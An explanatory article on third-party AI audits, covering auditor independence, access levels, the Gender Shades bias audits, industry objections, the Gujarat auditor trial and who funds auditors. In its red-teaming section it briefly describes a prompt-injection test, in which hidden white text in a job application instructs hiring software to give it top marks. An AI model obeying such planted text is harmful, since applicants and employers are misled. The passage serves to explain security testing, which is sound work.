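# Third-party AI audits: independence, complaint channels and the limits of audit reports

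## What is a third-party AI audit?

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by people who did not build the system and do not buy or sell it. The auditors check the system or company against stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own claims, and report how far it meets them. Audited systems range from software that ranks job applicants to the general-purpose models of the largest AI companies.

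Audits are routine in finance, healthcare and food safety. They have only recently been used in AI, and writers do not yet agree on what the word "audit" covers there. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, examined work by regulators, law firms, consultancies, journalists and civil society groups, and called the field "muddled and imprecise".

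### First, second and third parties

Audits are classed as first-, second- or third-party by the auditor's relationship to the auditee, the organisation being audited. The current international standard, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a first-party audit as one that an organisation carries out on itself or has someone carry out on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation and is usually a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organisation, such as one that issues certificates, or a government agency or regulator.

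*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives AI examples of first-, second- and third-party audits. A company's AI ethics team does a first-party audit when it tests the company's products. A public agency that wants to buy an AI product arranges a second-party audit when it has someone check the product for bias first. The US Food and Drug Administration does a third-party audit when it examines a medical AI tool before the tool goes on sale.

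Hired consultants are hard to classify as first-party or third-party auditors. If a company pays a consultancy to examine its product, ISO's phrase "on behalf of" could make this a first-party audit. Raji and colleagues note that some people would call it third-party, while others would still not consider it external oversight because the company pays for it. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contract with the auditee as an "internal" auditor, including the auditors whom Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires for large online platforms and calls "independent". Whether an auditor built, buys or sells the system is a question of fact, and a paid consultant may do none of these, but that doesn't settle how much the fee affects the consultant's independence.

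### The parts of an audit

Accountants have had longer to work out what an audit consists of. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes international standards for them, lists five elements in its framework for this kind of work (IAASB, 2021): a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), identifies the three parties as the practitioner, the party responsible for the information, and the people who will use the report. For an AI audit, it is convenient to regroup these elements as the auditee, the criteria, the evidence, the conclusion and the people who rely on it.

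For example, a retailer might use software that scores job applications and passes those with high scores to a human recruiter.

**The auditee** could be the retailer or the vendor that sells the software. An audit of the retailer covers one employer's use of the tool on its own applicants, while an audit of the vendor covers the tool as sold to all customers. ISO distinguishes the auditee from the audit client, which is whoever asks for the audit. If the retailer is the auditee, the client might be the retailer itself or a regulator.

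**The criteria** have to be definite enough for evidence to count against them. Birhane and colleagues place a list of AI principles at the vague end and the four-fifths rule at the precise end. That rule is a rule of thumb from US employment law: if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often, the gap is a warning sign of discrimination. The ratio between the two rates is the impact ratio. (New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly calculation of this kind for hiring tools.)

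**The evidence** is a year of the retailer's records. The software passed 120 of the 400 men who applied (30%) and 63 of the 300 women (21%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. ISO asks that audit evidence be verifiable and accepts that it will usually be a sample, since auditors have limited time and money. The auditor would want to check that the records are complete, perhaps by matching them against the count of applications received.

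**The conclusion** is the auditor's judgment of all the findings together. A finding is the result of comparing a piece of evidence with a criterion. For example, 0.70 is below 0.80, so the tool fails for women. If the ratios by race and ethnicity were all above 0.80, the auditor might conclude that the retailer's use of the tool met the rule for race and ethnicity that year but not for sex. Auditors call the degree of confidence a conclusion justifies *assurance*, and accountants signal it in their wording. They state an opinion outright after thorough work, but after more limited work they say only whether anything has come to their attention that suggests a material error.

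**The people who rely on it** may include job applicants, a regulator, the retailer's board and other employers considering the software. Under the accountants' framework, an engagement counts as assurance only if the report has at least one intended user besides the party responsible for the information. If the consultant's report goes only to the retailer, the job is closer to consulting. IAASB tells its practitioners to avoid the words "audit" and "assurance" in reports that readers could mistake for assurance reports.

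The invented audit also does not show whether high scorers turn out to be good employees, because none of its criteria covered this. Raji and colleagues report a similar real-world criticism of HireVue, a company that sells hiring software. Critics said it concentrated on fairness and drew attention away from harder questions, including whether such a product works.

### Evaluations, red-teaming, certificates and impact assessments

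With those parts in hand, it is easier to say what separates an audit from its neighbours.

An evaluation measures something. For example, a researcher might send the retailer's software a thousand pairs of applications, identical except for a man's or a woman's name, and record the scores. The scores may well become evidence in an audit, but the researcher has not judged whether anyone has met a requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as an umbrella term that includes evaluation and verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic assessment that ends in assurance about a claim or a standard.

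Red-teaming is testing by attack. For example, a red-teamer might hide white text in an application, telling the software to give it top marks. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, distinguishes two purposes for these exercises. Looking for harms nobody has thought of calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while checking a particular safeguard calls for specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, which proves that a weakness exists. Neither result amounts to an audit unless someone has specified in advance what the system must withstand.

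Testing by outsiders is not always an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, describes three jobs that outside assessors do for its members. They confirm the developer's own tests, apply different methods, or lend expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Confirming the developer's tests is close to auditing, since the assessor checks whether the developer's safety conclusions follow from its evidence. Lending expertise and staff is extra help for the developer. The Forum says its account does not cover broader AI auditing.

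Certification, by contrast, normally includes a third-party audit, in which an outside body audits an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate if it passes. The standards behind ISO's auditing guidelines concern management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. The software vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate for how it manages quality while its product scored 0.70 at the retailer.

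An impact assessment covers wider questions than an audit, such as who stands to lose if the retailer lets software screen applicants at all. Raji and colleagues describe these assessments as more open-ended than audits, with room to reflect on trade-offs, and say that organisations usually assess themselves. Their usage is not fully consistent, however, because one of their examples of a third-party audit is a human rights impact assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook engaged an outside non-profit.

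The word "audit" in a title is weak evidence of what was done. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on auditing AI systems beyond the model alone. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. Aerospace certification, which the paper uses for comparison, requires independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the fault, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system.

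### Models, products and organisations

*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes three kinds of audit. Model audits examine the performance of the model itself, application audits examine the performance of applications built on it, and governance audits examine the processes of the organisation that provides it. The paper argues that these audits give effective assurance only when they are coordinated.

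In the hiring case, the model might be a general-purpose language model that the vendor rents from a large AI company. The product is everything the vendor adds to it, including the instructions the model receives, the program that extracts text from applications and the cut-off score. Even if the model treats men and women alike in tests, the product may still treat them differently. For example, the text extractor might drop part-time jobs, which would leave apparent career gaps in more women's applications than men's. People in the organisation decide whether to answer a complaint about the cut-off and whether to retest the tool after an update.

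Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% the full system. They think the aerospace industry has learned to look at the whole system, and they trace the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, largely to failures in how parts of the aircraft, its software and its crews worked together. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover the whole company, because some of the harms that concern them, such as the theft of a model or misbehaviour by a model used only internally, would never show up in a test of a public product. They also think an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too.

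Some audits fall outside the three-way split. Birhane and colleagues also found audits of datasets and what they call ecosystem audits, which study the people around a system. In one ecosystem audit, researchers held workshops on child welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families.

### What the auditor sees and what the public gets

How much an auditor can find out depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor of the hiring software can feed it applications and read the scores, and nothing more. White-box access opens up the inside: the numerical weights that the model learned in training, its internal activity as it produces a score, and the ability to train it further and see what changes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put various shades of grey between the two. They add "outside-the-box" access,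 which covers documents, source code, training data and the company's internal test results. (Usage varies a little. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access.)

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. This is broadly compatible with the title of Casper and colleagues' paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, since the minimum access for an audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

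Companies have some fair reasons for not giving the public the same view. The weights may be a vendor's most valuable asset, and the retailer's records contain applicants' personal details. At a frontier developer, a full account of how a model might assist with weapons could help someone build one. Much of the material would also mean little to a reader without training. In an audit, the auditor therefore studies the confidential material under a duty of secrecy, and the public receives a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board and in some cases a regulator should get the full report, and everyone else a summary or a redacted version. They also want auditors to check what the company has already published for accuracy and unnecessary redactions.

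An audit is an indirect transparency tool. A woman whom the software rejected still cannot see the records, and has to trust the auditor's word that it was fair instead of the company's. She is better off only if the auditor is competent, saw enough, and had less reason than the company to mislead her. She cannot judge any of that from a sentence saying that independent experts reviewed the software. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers cannot interpret a result without knowing the auditor's access and methods, and the IAASB requires as a precondition that the intended users can see the criteria. Brundage and colleagues would also have every report include a grade on a four-step scale they call AI Assurance Levels.

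The argument from secrecy is weaker for models whose developers have released the weights, because anyone can download and test them. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to models whose weights stay private.

### Audits without permission

In a commissioned audit, someone engages the auditor, and the company being audited supplies at least some of the material. Journalists, academics and civil society groups also examine AI systems without being asked. Birhane and colleagues call them external auditors. They have no contract with the company, and they choose their targets according to the concerns of the public they serve.

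Raji and colleagues note that such work is not conventionally called auditing. Birhane and colleagues include it if it names a specific target, measures that target against a stated expectation and aims to hold someone to account. Birhane and colleagues' reading seems better, because the work has all five parts of an audit even though the auditee is unwilling.

The main drawback of auditing a company without its cooperation is limited evidence. Uninvited auditors rarely get more than black-box access, and sometimes they cannot get even that and have to test a substitute. To audit Proctorio, a product that monitors students during online exams, researchers tested the open-source software it runs on. A company can reply that the substitute is not its product. Birhane and colleagues also warn that external auditors face retaliation and attacks on their methods.

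Uninvited auditors gain control over what they ask and what they publish. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which was followed by conflicting accounts of the results, as an example of what can happen when the company manages the release. They also give the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which regularly tested vendors' facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after Gender Shades, an uninvited audit from the Algorithmic Justice League. The institute's tests then showed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

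## Why are independent audits treated as the strongest form of accountability?

A company could also answer for its AI systems more cheaply than through an audit, by assessing them itself or by publishing enough about them for other people to judge. But a company gains from a favourable assessment, so outsiders have reason to doubt one it wrote itself. Publication doesn't remove that doubt, because much of the evidence is confidential or too technical for most readers. An independent auditor can check that evidence on their behalf.

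The US government took up this argument before most AI companies did. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received more than 1,400 comments on AI accountability in 2023 and called for a system of audits in March 2024, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). The title of an Axios article from the month before, *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024), was a fair summary of the situation. By September 2026 there were enough plans for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights non-profit, to publish a guide to them, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, covering state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each proposed some form of outside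 oversight, as Kat Duffy pointed out on a Lawfare podcast, modelled variously on aviation safety, nuclear governance and the body that supervises US stockbrokers.

### Companies that grade themselves

Advocates of independent audits usually compare self-assessment to schoolwork. Brundage and colleagues object to companies "checking their own homework", and the Center for AI Policy's *Hickenlooper on AI Auditing Standards* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper likened self-regulation to letting high-school students grade their own papers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury's version is the most useful because a company can grade itself honestly on a test it made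 too easy. For example, MIT News's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* describes a large US technology company whose researchers reported over 97% accuracy for a face-recognition system, using a test set in which more than 77% of the faces were male and more than 83% were white.

In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), which covers both audits and red-teaming by outsiders, the NTIA says self-assessment is unlikely to be enough because people who evaluate their own organisation may be more forgiving than outsiders. It quotes the engineers' association IEEE, which called letting developers certify their own software a clear conflict of interest. The NTIA does grant that a company's own assessors have better access to the relevant material, and that internal assessment was the more mature practice at the time.

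Hiring an outside auditor doesn't automatically solve this. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on their private information. The Federation of American Scientists goes further in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), saying that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the company or vendors it selected. "Entirely" is too strong, given the uninvited audits already described, but few of those auditors see confidential information.

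### Why publication is not enough

According to Brundage and colleagues, even a long report on a new model's safety tests rarely lets readers establish the precise conditions of each test, whether its result holds outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding. Reading the report more closely won't answer these questions, because they are mostly about what the company left out.

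Compulsory publication may also make the underlying work worse. BSA, a trade association of software companies, told the NTIA that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine themselves less thoroughly and bring fewer problems to light. The NTIA accepted that pressure of this kind could be counter-productive. BSA meant this as an argument against disclosure rules, but it also favours audits over disclosure, because an auditor can read a frank internal document without releasing it. (The advantage is only partial. An employee who expects an auditor to read a memo may also word it carefully.)

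Some organizations need a trustworthy outside judgment to make their own decisions. According to an article in Fortune (2026), insurers struggle to cover catastrophic risks from the most capable models because they have no trusted third-party basis for estimating them. A developer's own estimate would be of little use to an insurer that could lose money if the estimate were wrong.

Internal assessment is still useful, because an auditor has much less to examine if the company has done no testing of its own. In *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), the NTIA recommends a mix, in which outsiders verify the company's own assessments and independent evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems.

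### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best evidence on whether outside audits change products comes from software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, classified faces as male or female. They built their own test set from photographs of parliamentarians, with far more women and dark-skinned people than such sets usually had. It contained 1,270 faces, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page. A dermatologic surgeon helped code each person's skin tone. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the three error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

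The researchers sent the paper to the companies in December 2017, without naming them in it, and published the names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, to see how companies that had not faced the publicity performed.

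| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between groups, 2017 | Gap between groups, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (audited) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (audited) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM (audited) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos (not audited) | not measured | 6.6% | not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (not audited) | not measured | 8.7% | not measured | 31.4 points |

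The gap is the difference between a product's error rates for the groups it classified least and most accurately. In 2018, every product did worst on darker-skinned women. Their error rate had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the audited companies, while Kairos misclassified 22.5% of them and Amazon 31.4%.

Amazon and Kairos are not a true control group, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and their rate of improvement is unknown. Some evidence also suggests that IBM was already working on the problem. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News in February 2018 that the new model had taken eight or nine months and was not specifically a response to Gender Shades, which would put the start of the work well before IBM received the paper. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and Puri said that IBM had taken up the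 questions it raised. The audit probably sped up and guided work that at least one company would have done anyway.

IBM also ran its own version of the test on its new product and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The difference came largely from IBM's decision to count only cases where the software was at least 99% confident. That may be a defensible way to measure a product whose customers can ignore uncertain answers, but a company is likely to make such choices in its own favour. Without the outside measurement, the public would have had only the lower number.

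A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), used a different set of photographs and found gender classification gaps of 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai, another vendor. Amazon, previously in the unaudited group, had by then been publicly audited and had updated its product. Its small gap fits the earlier pattern and strengthens the case that publicity made a difference. However, Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task on which they had been publicly audited. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only what outsiders publicly test.

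Gender Shades supports only part of the argument for audits. Buolamwini and Gebru had just black-box access and published everything, so their success is evidence that independent testing combined with bad publicity can change a product, but not that an auditor who reads confidential files and issues a summary will have the same effect.

### The industry's objections

BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* sets out the most detailed industry case against making audits compulsory, though BSA does not object to companies choosing an audit for commercial reasons. Its main complaint is that the standards are immature. BSA argues that financial audits work because there are settled accounting rules to audit against and because Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors. AI had nothing comparable, and ISO's standard for AI audits was still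 a draft when BSA wrote. Several commenters made similar points to the NTIA, including the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which called third-party audits an immature way to detect or reduce bias.

The NTIA concedes most of the facts here, including that the lack of agreed standards is a barrier. It answers that auditors who lack a common standard should disclose their scope and method so readers can understand and compare the results. Some audits also don't need an industry standard, because the auditor only checks whether the system performs as the company claims. Buolamwini and Gebru built a test without waiting for a standard. This reply seems good enough for a first generation of audits. It is weaker if a law attaches penalties to the result, since one auditor might pass a product that another, using a different method, would fail.

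BSA is also concerned about trade secrets, because an audit obliges a company to give outsiders sensitive material, possibly including customers' personal data, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they pay to break into their systems. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The non-profit OpenMined proposed to the NTIA that auditors be able to run specific queries on the data without obtaining the data itself. These measures reduce the risk without eliminating it, but the objection is a much stronger argument against publication, which exposes the material to everyone.

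Cost is another objection. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and BSA fears that a mandate would favour large companies over small ones, which could more easily assess themselves with existing staff. In *Required Evaluations* (2024), the NTIA answers that governments can hold costs down, for instance by sharing the expense of developing standards and building on records companies already keep. It also cites a group of certification experts who consider the cost modest compared with that of developing the system. That answers the objection for a frontier developer, but a ten-person company selling software to local employers is in a different position. Protofect, another commenter, suggested tiered audits, which make more sense for such a company than a uniform requirement.

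### Audits that protect the company

Other critics worry that audits will be too easy on industry. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed audit system could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives the example of New York City's hiring law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

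An audit could end up protecting the company being audited. BSA notes that some US states give legal protection to companies that comply with recognised cybersecurity standards. If legislators did the same for AI, a company that had passed a narrow audit could cite its certificate in its defence when sued over a harm the auditor never looked for. Even without such a law, a claim to have passed an audit may reassure customers who cannot check it. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that such claims are hard to verify while audit practice remains poorly defined, and that they may make bias and harm worse. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, think that rules relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the largest companies and hinder regulators.

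Defenders of audits mostly answer by asking for more supervision of the auditors. One commenter, Farley, told the NTIA that the market probably rewards lax audits, if it rewards audits at all, so government should strengthen auditors' independence. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the PCAOB, which BSA credits for making financial audits work. The two sides agree to a surprising extent on what a mature system would contain, but disagree about whether to require audits before it exists. One drawback of waiting, which BSA's paper does not weigh, is that people go on using the unaudited products in the meantime.

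### What the argument needs

Audits lose their advantage over self-assessment if the auditor has the same reasons as the company to find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to be free from both commercial and political influence. Commercial independence depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. A government examiner avoids that problem but may face political influence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

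Auditors also have to be good enough to find what the company missed or hid. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, according to the article in Fortune, so the people best able to audit them often have the closest ties to them. The NTIA supports professional certification for auditors, and ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, would make certified auditors liable for false assurance. But ForHumanity also thought that auditors who face liability should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions, and a list of such questions is likely to be narrow in the way that worries CDT.

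Without access to a developer's files, an auditor can judge only public material. Brundage and colleagues say that most third-party assessment today is done this way, and that developers who do open their files usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Deborah Raji, co-author of the Gender Shades follow-up, proposed in 2021 that US law should require access for certified auditors, arranged by a regulator. The plan, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, also included a board to certify and oversee auditors and a national system of incident reports to help decide what to audit first.

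Finally, an audit holds a developer accountable only if a bad finding has consequences. For Gender Shades the consequence was embarrassment, made worse because the paper named three competitors at once. That worked for an error rate, which any newspaper could print, but it would probably work less well for a finding that a developer's internal controls are weak, especially if the public sees only a redacted summary. Current proposals differ widely on what the consequences should be, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a group that campaigns for outside verification. GAAIA would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. OpenAI's would give the government an advisory role, so a company could receive a damning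 report, hear the government's advice and release the model anyway.

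## What makes an auditor independent?

An AI auditor can be independent of the company in one respect and tied to it in another. Professional codes treat auditors as either free of compromising interests or not, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). That yes-or-no test is a poor guide to AI audits. It is more useful to ask separately who chose the auditor, who paid, who decided what the audit would cover, who controlled publication, and what other business or jobs the auditor might hope to get from the company. Raji and colleagues think an audit may in practice be no different from the company auditing itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little about the findings.

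### How each tie can bend a finding

Letting a company choose its auditor can make audits more lenient, even if nobody asks for a favour. Raji and colleagues, who reviewed research on audits in other industries, cite studies of vehicle inspection. Drivers who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to a station that has failed their car, so strict stations lose customers to lax ones. An AI vendor choosing among several audit firms could put the same pressure on them. The vendor has further influence because the company that pays for an audit usually decides whether to hire the auditor again.

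A company's control over an audit's scope is harder to spot, because every sentence of the report may be true. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered the documentation for only one of the company's job assessments and included no independent testing of its data or models, so it revealed very little about HireVue's other products.

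HireVue also made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results, and a contract limited how much of their findings Pymetrics' auditors could share. Milder arrangements exist. The non-profit METR, which tests the most advanced AI agents, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report in 2026. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version but had no editorial control. A company could therefore hold back a fact but not rewrite a conclusion. (Holding back a fact is still worth something, because readers find it harder to check a conclusion without the evidence.)

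Auditors may also want to sell other services to the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, also earned consulting fees from it. Many people blame Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client for accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues cite similar findings elsewhere. Emissions-testing stations were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits when they had more chances to sell drivers other services, and pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also offered those executives other services. However, one study found that the chance of extra business could lower the quality of legally required audits, but not of expert reports written for takeover targets.

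An AI auditor who hopes to work for the company being audited has a reason to be lenient, whoever pays for the audit. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that the few people qualified to audit a frontier developer often get lucrative job offers from the companies they would audit. Familiarity can also weaken independence. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

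### The Gujarat trial

Much of this evidence comes from comparing auditors who already worked under different conditions and may have differed in other ways too. A randomised trial avoids that problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one for two years with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

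Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to undergo a yearly audit. For the factories in the trial, a private firm visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, and concluded that auditors often didn't take all the readings.

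The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 in the treatment group and 240 under the old rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treatment factory, which had to accept that auditor. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money they had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and those in between earned 40,000.

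Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. The auditors had put 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where 19% of the re-checks fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

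In the treatment group, the rate of false compliance was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at their treatment factories than at their others, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. The auditors still weren't completely honest, since 39% of particulate readings in the treatment group were in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

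The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, mostly because of cleaner water. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute the gap between these two results to how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or ordered a power cut in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they cleaned up the most. The estimated effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of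 readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

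### From factories to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, though they believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market. The closest match in AI to the market they studied is probably the bias audit of hiring software. Many employers need one, the calculation is standard, and a second auditor could repeat it from the same records.

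Checking an auditor's work is harder when the audit covers a frontier developer. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on a model if the developer kept the exact version. But no instrument can measure whether a company's defences against theft are adequate, and two honest experts might disagree. If an auditor's pay depended on matching the re-checker's opinion, the auditor would have a reason to guess that opinion.

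Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers could use. Far fewer organisations could examine a frontier developer, and each would need time to learn how the company works. For complex settings such as finance, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also note that auditors may have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms, but they think recent US history shows that this incentive is not enough without regulators.

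Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories that cut pollution most were those most likely to face that penalty. Where an AI company faces no penalty, the same reforms might make audit reports more honest without leading the company to change its product.

### Who could pay instead

In every third-party audit market the researchers knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. There are several alternatives to this arrangement.

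| Who pays | Whom the auditor has to please | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | It shops for a lenient auditor or pays too little for proper work |
| All companies, through a levy | Whoever runs the pool | Companies may still choose their own auditors |
| A regulator, which also appoints the auditor | The regulator | Political pressure, or a budget too small to attract experts |
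| An insurer or investor | The insurer or investor | The audit may cover only risks that cost the payer money |
| Donors | The donors | The company can refuse access |

Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Who chooses the auditor seems more important than who pays. A central fund would stop a company from withholding the fee, but if companies could still pick their auditors, lenient firms would get more work.

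Some evidence supports letting the people who rely on a report pay for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Insurers could take the investors' role in AI. Kahn suggests that they might require an audit before covering AI developers or businesses that depend on AI models. An insurer wants to know about losses it may have to pay for, but it has less reason to care about someone who was unfairly rejected for a job and will never make a claim.

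### Reviewers who refuse the fee

METR has gone furthest in refusing industry money. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier companies' employees. It is funded mainly by donations and also has a small contract to give the European AI Office technical help. Even so, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over the preceding six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. However, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or provides meaningful oversight.

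AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has a looser rule. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded it after seven years at OpenAI. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that it accepts no cash from frontier developers but accepts API credits, which pay for use of their models. According to Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, no donor provides most of the money, but the donors include several current and former employees of frontier companies, none of them executives. METR's rule would exclude the current employees. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but employees who own shares in a developer also stand to lose money if an audit damages the company. The risk is smaller than it would be for an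 audit firm, because AVERI is a think tank that plans some pilot audits but doesn't want to build an auditing business.

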